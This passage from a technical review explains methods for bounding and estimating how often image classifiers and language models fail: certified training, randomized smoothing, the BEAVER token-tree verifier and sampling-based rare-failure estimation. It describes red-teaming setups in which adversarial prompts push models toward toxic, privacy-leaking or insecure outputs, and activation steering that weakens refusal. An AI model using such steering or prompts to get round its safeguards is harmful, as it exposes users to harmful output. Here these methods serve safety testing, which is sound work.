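Developers can also narrow the gap by training the network to be easier to verify. Certified training uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs and penalizes the network when those bounds allow a wrong label. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network on attacked inputs. They then train a "student" with the same architecture, combining the certified training penalty with the goal of reproducing the teacher's predictions even when the student's own input is attacked. They certify the student with α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier.

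| Images, largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| | Student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
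| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's unresolved share is less than one point. This is about the same as the sampling margin for the 10,000 test images, so a better verifier would add little. The small unresolved share comes with a 20-point loss of accuracy on unchanged images.

The teachers' "about 0%" is much less certain. It means the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. By the zero-failure formula from the first section, those ten failures show only that the verifier would certify less than 26% of images, at 95% confidence. The teacher may still be robust on images the verifier couldn't certify. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anything up to 42.0%, while the student's is between 35.8% and 36.7%, so the teacher may well be the more robust of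 the two, although the student is the better choice for a buyer who needs a proof.

A ranking by certified accuracy has the same weakness. Melis and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network in the same setup with a different method, CC-DIST. At 2/255, its robust accuracy is between 59.8% and 70.0%, compared with 65.2% to 68.4% for a network trained with their own method. Their network has higher certified accuracy but lower accuracy under attack. Since its range lies inside the CC-DIST network's range, these results don't establish which network is more robust.

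### Randomized smoothing

The verifiers above analyze a network's arithmetic, which becomes too slow as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying a different classifier built on top of the network. This smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds separate random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the category predicted most often. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ.

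*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25. Certifying one image takes four steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent category as the candidate.
2. Run it on 10,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would favor whichever category had been lucky in them.
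3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote, with an error probability of 0.1%.
4. If p is below 0.5, abstain. Otherwise, certify every image within a Euclidean distance of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the candidate gets 9,000 of the 10,000 votes. Then p is about 0.89, which corresponds to 1.23 standard deviations, and R is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31.

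This covers every attack within that distance because moving the image by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case for the defender, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. Even then, the candidate's share of the vote after the move is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.1 could reduce the share from 89% to no less than about 80%. The attacker would have to move the image by 0.31 to bring it down to 50%, where another category could win.

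Sampling therefore gives a worst-case guarantee here, which it could not do for the adversarial density that PROVERO tests. An ordinary network can change its label at a single isolated input that random draws will almost certainly miss. A vote over the cloud shifts only gradually as the image changes, so samples around one image are enough to bound the vote at every nearby image.

Each image still has a 0.1% chance of error. Over 10,000 test images, this allows about ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. To have 99.9% confidence that every certificate is correct, a tester has to divide the 0.1% among the images, as PROVERO divides its error allowance among tests.

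The main drawback is the number of runs, 10,100 per image or 101 million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Extra runs increase the radius slowly. If every copy votes for the same category, the largest radius the method can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.62 with 1,000 copies, 0.80 with 10,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise also increases it, but the network then has to recognize noisier images. *CEAR* (2026) tests noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for this reason.

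The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The underlying network may still change its label after a tiny change to the image, so a company that relies on the certificate has to deploy the voting procedure and classify many noisy copies of the image for every prediction. With a limited number of copies, the vote can occasionally differ from the ideal majority that the certificate describes.

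Certified accuracies from smoothing are also hard to compare with those in the previous table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* measures certified accuracy at a distance of 0.25, which covers changes of only about 1/255 to every value.

### The same networks under attack and under noise

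In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues report attack results as a fraction of all test images, but noise results as a fraction of only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying the noise result by the network's accuracy without noise converts it to a fraction of all test images. The table includes the converted results for the three CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier and three more with the same architecture.

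| Training | Correct without noise | Correct, noise up to 0.03 | Correct, noise up to 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 44.0% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 49.0% |

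(TRADES trains the network to give similar outputs for original and attacked images. AT-PR looks for the attacked image with the largest area of violations around it and trains on that.)

With ordinary training, the two percentages differ by almost 93 points under small noise. Training on PGD attacks reduces the difference to 37 points, mainly by raising accuracy under attack. It also lowers accuracy under small noise by nine points, because the network makes more mistakes on unchanged images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on attacks improves resistance to noise "for free", which is true of the images the network classifies correctly to begin with. The ordinary network is still better for a user who meets only small random noise, but under noise of up to 0.12, the network trained on attacks is 35 points more accurate.

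AT-PR does well in every column, but each pass through the training data takes 160 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for PGD training. KL-PGD, a variant of PGD training, gets nearly the same results as AT-PR and takes 27 seconds per pass.

Robust accuracy measured on training images can greatly overstate robust accuracy on new images. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack is 49.5% on test images and 25 percentage points higher on the images used in training.

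The results under noise also depend on the kind of noise, even at the same nominal size of 0.12. On images it classifies correctly without noise, the ordinary network keeps the correct label 47.1% of the time under uniform noise but only 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.8% under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. For the PGD-trained network, the range is much narrower, from 94.9% to 91.3%.

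### When nobody knows the noise distribution

A tester rarely knows what kind of noise a deployed system will meet. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* therefore proposes a measure in which the tester specifies a set of possible noise distributions instead of a single one. The robust fraction is the lowest value that any distribution in the set produces.

If the set of distributions includes every distribution within the perturbation region, one of them puts all its weight on a single violating input, and the measure equals robust accuracy. For the hospital's network A from the first section, that distribution would always produce one of the two violating pairs, so the robust fraction would be zero instead of 99.5%. With a smaller set, the measure lies between robust accuracy and the result for any one distribution in the set.

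In practice, the method searches among mixtures of several bell curves. A small auxiliary network sets the position, spread and weight of each curve, and training adjusts them to make the classifier fail as often as possible. The tester then draws noise from the finished mixture and counts the correct classifications. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, two CIFAR-10 networks gave these results, again counting only images that they classify correctly without noise:

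| Noise | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Learned mixture | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |

ResNet-18 looks better under uniform and Gaussian noise, and ResNet-50 looks better under the learned noise. A buyer who doesn't know the noise distribution in use therefore can't assume that a ranking under uniform noise will hold.

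*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* presents the learned result as a conservative estimate of how robust a model is "at least". However, the search may miss the worst distribution in the set, and the true minimum is then lower than reported. In the paper's tests on ResNet-18, the 76.3% comes from mixtures that can depend on both the image and its correct label. When the mixture could depend only on the label, the search found one that reduced the robust fraction to 64.9%. The larger set includes that mixture, so its minimum cannot be above 64.9%, apart from a small sampling error. Like an attack, the search gives an upper bound on the minimum, and a tester should report its result as the worst distribution found so far.

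## Bounding the probability of an unacceptable language model response

Testers of image classifiers often have to guess what noise the classifiers will encounter, but a language model defines the distribution of its own responses. Anyone who can read its token probabilities can therefore calculate the probability of a particular response without sampling.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. For a fixed prompt, the robust fraction R is the sum of these products over every response that the oracle accepts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible sequences of 32 tokens, which is too many to sum over, so verifiers compute part of the sum and bound the rest.

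### A tree of tokens

The possible responses form a tree, with the prompt at the root and, at each point, one branch for every token that could come next. Wadhwa and colleagues explain their verifier, BEAVER, with a toy model that is asked to list files and responds with a short command. The oracle rejects any response that contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the path of the system's password file.

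Running the model once on a given text, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all the next tokens. In the example, the first pass gives `ls` 60%, `echo` 15%, `rm` 12%, `chmod` 5%, `cat` 5% and an empty response 3%. BEAVER always expands the most probable unfinished sequence, so the second pass covers what follows `ls`. The response continues with `-la` (36% of the total probability), ends there (18%) or continues with `-R` (6%). After eight passes, the probability divides like this:

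| Sequence | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la`, complete | 30% | satisfies |
| `ls`, complete | 18% | satisfies |
| `echo ~`, complete | 10% | satisfies |
| `rm -rf /home`, complete | 9% | violates |
| Eight other sequences, at most 6% each | 33% | unresolved |

R is therefore between 58% and 91%. BEAVER stops here because no unresolved sequence has a probability above 8%, the tolerance the user set.

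Some of the unresolved 33% would be easy to resolve. Four of the eight sequences are already complete, so the oracle could judge them without another forward pass. Two of those four contain `rm`, with a combined probability of 3%. Rejecting them would lower the upper bound from 91% to 88%, which would show that the model misses a requirement of 90%. The published stopping rule ignores them, so the upper bound stays at 91% and the result is inconclusive.

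BEAVER can also apply the oracle earlier if later tokens can't undo a violation. A command that begins with `rm` will contain `rm` however it continues, so the verifier can reject the whole branch immediately. With this shortcut, the upper bound falls to 83% after only five passes.

### What BEAVER's search order guarantees

Wadhwa and colleagues posted BEAVER in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They prove that its search order reaches the user's tolerance in the fewest forward passes among verifiers that expand one sequence per pass. The proof relies on the fact that a sequence is never more probable than its beginning. Any such verifier has to expand every unfinished sequence whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

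The same reasoning limits the number of passes BEAVER needs. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to at most 100%, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed a tolerance of 0.1%. For responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes.

However, the tolerance applies to each unresolved sequence separately, so their total can exceed it. In the toy example, the tolerance was 8% and the unresolved share was 33%. A different search order could therefore settle more prompts than BEAVER does, though with more computation. Wadhwa and colleagues tried two alternatives that settled a few more prompts as safe on one task, using 30% to 40% more passes.

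BEAVER saves memory by dropping the least likely tokens at each step. It keeps its bounds valid by adding their probability to the upper bound, as though the oracle had accepted them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents an earlier tool, LLMChecker, which verifies a model restricted to its most probable tokens, so its results describe the restricted model.

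In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) use LLMChecker's restriction but count the discarded branches as unknown. They gave four models 100 harmful requests and used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses its most probable token. None of the models gave a harmful response. But in the truncated trees, harmful responses had a probability of 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B. The true figures could be higher, because truncation can discard much of the probability. A verifier that keeps 90% of the probability at each step may have only 12% left after 20 tokens (0.9^20).

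### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Every prompt combines a request from a standard test collection with instructions that push the model toward a violation.

- **Privacy:** The model sees five names with their email addresses and has to supply the address for a sixth name. A response violates the property if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Responses are at most 16 tokens long.
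- **Insecure code:** The model continues a program that stops just before a line labeled insecure. A response of up to 32 tokens violates the property if the code matches one of 64 known insecure patterns.
- **Toxicity:** The model finishes a sentence in up to 32 tokens. A response violates the property if Detoxify, a neural network that rates text for toxicity, gives it a score of at least 0.5 at any point.

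BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound on R is below 90%, and as safe if the lower bound is above 90%. Otherwise the prompt stays open. The table shows the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
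| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The models differ clearly on toxicity but hardly on privacy. A good result on one task also doesn't carry over to another. For example, Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky toxicity prompts but about as many risky code prompts as most of the others.

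BEAVER does best on privacy, where a model typically has only a few likely answers. It needed 19 passes per prompt on average, and the average gap between the bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points for every model. A sampler could draw little more than one full response in 19 passes, so no sampling method could produce bounds nearly as tight with that many. Code can continue in many more ways, and BEAVER left between 40% and 54% of code prompts unresolved. It took about two minutes on each code or toxicity prompt.

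### What the 7.6-fold advantage measures

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampling baseline under the same limit of 2,500 forward passes per prompt (500 for privacy). On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline did across the five models. For Gemma-3-12B, the baseline certified 52 prompts as risky and none as safe, leaving 248 open, while BEAVER certified 281 as risky and 1 as safe, leaving 18 open. On insecure code, the ratio of risky prompts was only 1.2. On privacy, the two methods found almost the same number of risky prompts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many passes.

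Unlike ordinary sampling, the baseline adds up the probabilities of the distinct complete responses it draws, so its bounds are as certain as BEAVER's. A particular 32-token response usually has a tiny probability, so even dozens of violations barely change the bound. When the baseline stopped on Gemma-3-12B's toxicity prompts, its upper bound on R still averaged 95.4%, compared with 31.7% for BEAVER.

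An ordinary tester would count the violations and calculate a binomial interval. If 15 of 30 responses to a prompt are toxic, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the violation rate starts at 31%, so the tester can call the prompt risky. If the true rate were 10% or less, the chance of seeing 15 or more violations would be at most one in 28 million. Generating the 30 responses takes at most 960 passes, within the limit of 2,500.

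The full limit allows 78 responses of 32 tokens. For a single prompt, 13 violations among the 78 are enough to show a rate above 10% at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all 300 verdicts at once, a tester can divide the allowed 5% error probability by 300, which raises the requirement to 20 violations. BEAVER's bounds imply an average violation rate of at least 68% for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, or about 53 violations in 78 responses. A binomial test would therefore also identify most of these risky prompts.

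Wadhwa and colleagues do not make this comparison for individual prompts in the main text or appendices. The 7.6-fold advantage therefore measures how much more BEAVER can prove than a sampler whose results must also be certain, not how many risky prompts ordinary sampling would miss. The paper correctly argues that sampling can overlook improbable violations, but a violation rate above 10% is not rare.

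The baseline also lacks BEAVER's shortcut. If a sampled response becomes toxic at its fifth token, every response with the same first five tokens is a violation. With the shortcut, the sampler could subtract the probability of those five tokens from its upper bound, and the bound would still be certain. The published baseline subtracts only the probability of the full response, so some of BEAVER's 7.6-fold advantage may come from the shortcut rather than the search order.

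The choice between the methods also depends on the budget. The table shows how BEAVER's unresolved share for Qwen3-4B on toxicity shrinks as the tolerance falls. The last column gives the maximum width of a 95% binomial interval if the tester uses the same number of passes on full-length responses.

| BEAVER's tolerance | Passes per prompt | BEAVER's unresolved share | Widest binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
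| 1% | 82 | 26.8 points | almost useless (2 responses) |
| 0.1% | 561 | 22.4 points | about 50 points (17 responses) |
| 0.01% | 4,068 | 17.8 points | about 18 points (127 responses) |

BEAVER gives much narrower bounds than sampling on a small budget, but the two are level at about 4,000 passes. Beyond that, sampling should give the narrower interval, because quadrupling the number of responses halves its width, while each tenfold cut in the tolerance has reduced BEAVER's unresolved share by less than five percentage points. BEAVER's bounds still have no sampling error, and it also lists actual violations with their probabilities.

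### Tiny violation rates that sampling misses

Nazeri and colleagues look for violation rates far below 10%. Their method explores part of the token tree and adds up the probabilities of the violating responses it finds. The total is a proven lower bound on the violation rate.

The experiments tested a handful of prompts and allowed about 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. The table shows results for two of the prompts, one for each model. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At 1.0 the model uses them unchanged, and at 0.2 it nearly always picks its most likely tokens.

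| Model | Temperature | Violations in samples | Upper limit from sampling (95%) | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 0 | 26.4% | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 | 26.4% | 2.3 × 10^−14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 0 | 3.8% | 3.8 × 10^−19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 0 | 5.2% | 4.3 × 10^−7 |

For Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1.0, the bound proves that the violation rate is not zero. If the true rate were 4.3 × 10^−7, a sampler would need about seven million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. But the true rate could be far higher, since the two results together place it between 4.3 × 10^−7 and 5.2%, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

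A lower bound of this kind cannot show that a model is safe, because it covers only the violations that the search has found. The unexplored part of the tree could contain any number of others. More computation can raise the bound but never lower it. Phi-4's bound of zero at temperature 0.2 could mean either that the model has no violations or that the search failed to reach them. VerQ2's partial counts for the Parkinson's networks had the same limitation.

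The bounds are also a poor way to compare settings. In another experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the bound fell by a factor of 19 when the temperature rose from 0.6 to 0.8, then rose by a factor of 83 at 1.0. The true violation rate is unlikely to change that erratically, and the search probably found different branches at each temperature.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it on 50 prompts per task, with the same number of passes as BEAVER. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, their version certified 20 prompts as risky and none as safe, while BEAVER certified 47 as risky. However, this comparison uses the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method to prove that rare violations exist at all.

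### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt doesn't establish how often other prompts are risky, so Wadhwa and colleagues also use sampling. They draw 300 prompts at random from a large, defined collection and run BEAVER on each. They then use the number of risky prompts to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the percentage of risky prompts in the whole collection. That percentage is a sampling estimate, although BEAVER proves the verdict on each sampled prompt.

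On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives an interval of 13.8% to 22.8% for the share it certifies as risky. The lower limit also holds for the true share of risky prompts, but the upper limit does not, because some of the 104 prompts it left undecided may be risky too. Counting these as risky, as with unresolved images, brings the total to 158 and raises the upper limit to 58.4%. At 95% confidence, between about 14% and 58% of the collection is therefore risky.

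For insecure code, the collection contains 4,096 prompts, made by placing each of 32 programming requests in 128 adversarial contexts. The result for Llama-3.3-70B, at least 46% risky, applies to these adversarial prompts, not to those of an ordinary programmer.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for defining such collections. A tester describes how to assemble a prompt from randomly chosen parts, and the program draws independent prompts, runs the model and calculates an interval. In one application, they showed simulated driving scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images and text, and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. From 200 scenes per condition, they estimated that the model answers correctly 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

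Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety risk, but the model made the more cautious error by advising against turning when the road was clear. It was better at judging whether to brake in rain (79% to 90%) than in clear weather (49% to 61%). The oracle only checks whether an answer is correct, so overly cautious and reckless errors count equally in the percentage.

Lumos can also call BEAVER on each prompt and average the results. This average estimates the probability that a randomly drawn prompt produces an acceptable response, which is different from the share of risky prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues defined ten groups of privacy prompts and drew 50 from each. Averaged over the groups, the lower and upper bounds on this probability were 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2-3B, and 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B.

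Much of that width comes from the statistical formula, an empirical Bernstein interval, which handles values anywhere between 0 and 1. In addition to a term that depends on how much the values vary, it adds a margin of

7 × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

on each side, where δ is the error allowance for that side. With n = 50 and δ = 0.025, this is 20.87 percentage points, even if all 50 prompts give the same value. Qwen3-4B's results show exactly this margin. In three groups the lower bound is 79.13%, or 100% minus the margin, so BEAVER had proved R to be practically 100% for every prompt. In another three the upper bound is 20.87%, so R was practically zero for every prompt. An average of 52% to 76% conceals this split.

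In the same experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues also drew a single response to each prompt and calculated an ordinary binomial interval, which was 94% to 99% acceptable for both models. They explain the discrepancy by saying that these responses reflect the model's default settings and not every response it could generate. That explanation seems insufficient for Qwen3-4B. If R is close to zero for every prompt in three groups out of ten, nearly every response drawn from those groups should be a violation, and the overall acceptable rate could hardly exceed 70%. Lower temperatures wouldn't explain the gap, because they favor the most probable responses. The two tests may have used different oracles or prompts, and until someone explains the difference, neither figure is a sound basis for a decision.

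### When the oracle is wrong

Every bound on R depends on the oracle's judgments. Suppose a fraction v of responses are truly unacceptable, the oracle misses a fraction m of these, and it wrongly rejects a fraction f of the acceptable ones. The violation rate according to the oracle is then

w = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

With v = 1%, m = 10% and f = 2%, w is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. A verifier with unlimited time would prove that the rate is exactly 2.88%, and a sampler's estimate would approach the same value.

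A tester who knows m and f can correct for them by solving for v:

v = (w − f) / (1 − m − f)

People have to label a sample of responses to estimate m and f, which brings back the sampling error that the proof was supposed to remove. If the sample only narrows f to between 1% and 3%, the true violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.1% when w is proven to be 2.88%.

False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. In most of the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, the oracle counted any response containing a phrase from a short list as harmful, so a refusal that mentioned one would count too. A proven bound of 4.3 × 10^−7 therefore shows that the model can produce one of the phrases. Someone has to read the responses to find out whether they would help anyone do harm.

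The privacy oracle in the BEAVER tests has a similar weakness. It checks for any of the 3,294 Enron addresses, and the published rule does not exempt the five in the prompt, so a model that only repeated one of those could count as leaking it. A model could also guess a correct address from the pattern in those five without having memorized it.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested how much their toxicity results depend on Detoxify's cutoff score. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, while Qwen3-4B had none at any cutoff. The conclusions about these models are therefore fairly stable, but this test can't detect mistakes that Detoxify makes at every cutoff, such as missing an insult that contains no offensive words.

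### Longer responses, other settings and closed models

The limit of 16 or 32 tokens is hard to raise. If a model's top token has a probability of 90% at every step, its most probable 32-token response has a probability of 3.4%, and its most probable 300-token response, roughly two paragraphs, has a probability of about 2 × 10^−14. Every complete response of that length would have a probability far below BEAVER's tolerance, so nearly all the probability would stay unresolved unless the oracle could reject responses early.

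A prompt that BEAVER certifies as risky under the 32-token cutoff remains risky for longer responses, because a response that is toxic within 32 tokens is still toxic if the model continues. A safe verdict covers only those first 32 tokens, so a longer response could still become toxic.

Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. BEAVER can't enumerate the possible chains, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the short answer that followed. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A proof about the answer therefore applies only to the chain before it, and testers still need to sample chains to estimate how often they lead to violations.

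Temperature and similar settings change the distribution of responses. The main BEAVER results use temperature 1.0, but companies often deploy models with sharper settings. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B on toxicity at temperature 0.7 and let it choose only among its most probable tokens, the number of risky prompts fell from 52 to 45, safe prompts rose from 144 to 234, and open prompts fell from 104 to 21. With greedy decoding, 31 prompts were risky, 269 were safe and none were open, since there is only one response to check for each prompt. Developers should therefore verify the settings that they plan to deploy. Sharper settings also take less compute to verify because they leave fewer probable responses. Even with identical settings, the results of two runs differed on three to six of the 300 prompts because the server's token probabilities varied slightly.

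BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for a large part of its vocabulary at every step. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can compute them for a model with downloadable weights. Companies that offer a model only as an online service generally don't provide these probabilities in full, so an outside tester has to rely on sampled responses.

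## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

If a language model answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion, it will fail about once a day. A tester would need about three billion random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure before release. A proof is usually infeasible too, because the verifiers in the previous sections handle only small networks or responses of a few dozen tokens.

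Multi-level splitting and importance sampling estimate the probability of rare failures by steering samples toward them and then correcting for the resulting bias. Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from the cases most likely to fail.

### Multi-level splitting

A rare failure often results from a series of less rare steps. Multi-level splitting, which dates from 1951 research on particle transmission, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the results. It requires a score for how close each case comes to violating the property. For an image classifier, the score can be the network's highest output for a wrong category minus its output for the correct one, and the label changes once this difference reaches zero.

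Suppose a network has one input x, uniform between 0 and 1, and violates the property when x is above 0.999999. The violation rate is one in a million. A tester who doesn't know this, but has a score that rises with x, could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 values of x and keep the 100 with the highest scores. These lie above about 0.9.
2. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again. Then move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step to a value below 0.9, until the copies have spread over the range from 0.9 to 1.
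3. Keep the 100 highest again, which now lie above about 0.99, and continue in the same way.

After five rounds, all the copies lie above about 0.99999 and roughly a tenth of them violate the property, so the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the copies at each level were independent, its relative standard error would be √(6 × 0.9/100), or 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million draws for the same precision. Splitting uses 6,000 copies, plus a run of the network for every random step.

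Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to neural networks. They tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties for which formal verifiers could establish the right answer. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that the network can violate and returned zero for the 328 that it never violates. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for a typical splitting run.

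The method also works on networks that are too large for most verifiers. For a photograph classifier with about two million parameters, the splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare the two methods. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes, while drawing five million plain samples took about an hour.

If a network has no violations, splitting would keep creating new levels forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, which was e^−250 (about 10^−109) in one experiment. They then report zero, which means only that the search ended without finding a violation.

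### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of case x under the real distribution and q(x) is its probability under the substitute, the estimate from k draws is

(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the draws that violate the property

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful response once in 10,000 samples, and an altered version of the model gives it 20% of the time. Each such response from the altered version gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A tester who draws 500 responses from the altered version will see the harmful one about 100 times, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.01%. With 500 responses from the original model, the tester would probably have seen none.

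Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this approach to estimate the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They create the altered version by activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, in this case by weakening the part associated with refusing. If the change is too strong, the altered version mostly writes harmful responses that the original would almost never produce, and the weights become erratic. They therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

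In one experiment, five open models each generated 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 sampled responses. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

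The 10,000-response figures are also sampling estimates, so the comparison does not check the method against known true rates. If one of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries. Some of the method's estimates are far too small for this check to cover. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12, and a tester would need about 600 billion responses for a good chance of seeing a single failure.

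### Scoring estimates against known values

To measure the error of such methods, researchers need rare failures whose true probability has already been established with a lot of computation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first such test for language models. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts. A "failure" meant that the model's most probable next token was a chosen target token. They ran 4.3 billion prompts for each combination of model and prompt type, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

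Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that use gradients to find prompts likely to produce the target token. Activation extrapolation needs no such prompts. It splits the model's internal state on each prompt into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. The estimate assumes that the two parts vary independently.

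Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate, but they also describe a case in which it must fail. A model might compute a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling has to find such an input, so it will estimate the probability of that output as zero, even though the true probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

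Comparing methods also requires a way to score their errors. Squared error is unsuitable because an estimate of 10^−6 for a true rate of 10^−9 is a thousand times too high but has a squared error of only about 10^−12. Wu and Hilton used a measure based on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, but it becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. They avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

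Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that needs no such adjustment. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^−α dt

multiplied by q^(α−2), so that the same relative error costs about the same at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets the relative cost of estimating too low. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. At α = 2, it costs almost five times as much. The rule is "proper", which means that a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by reporting anything other than an honest estimate.

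They also added a new method that runs multi-level splitting on the model's internal states. The table shows average losses on the same test, where lower is better.

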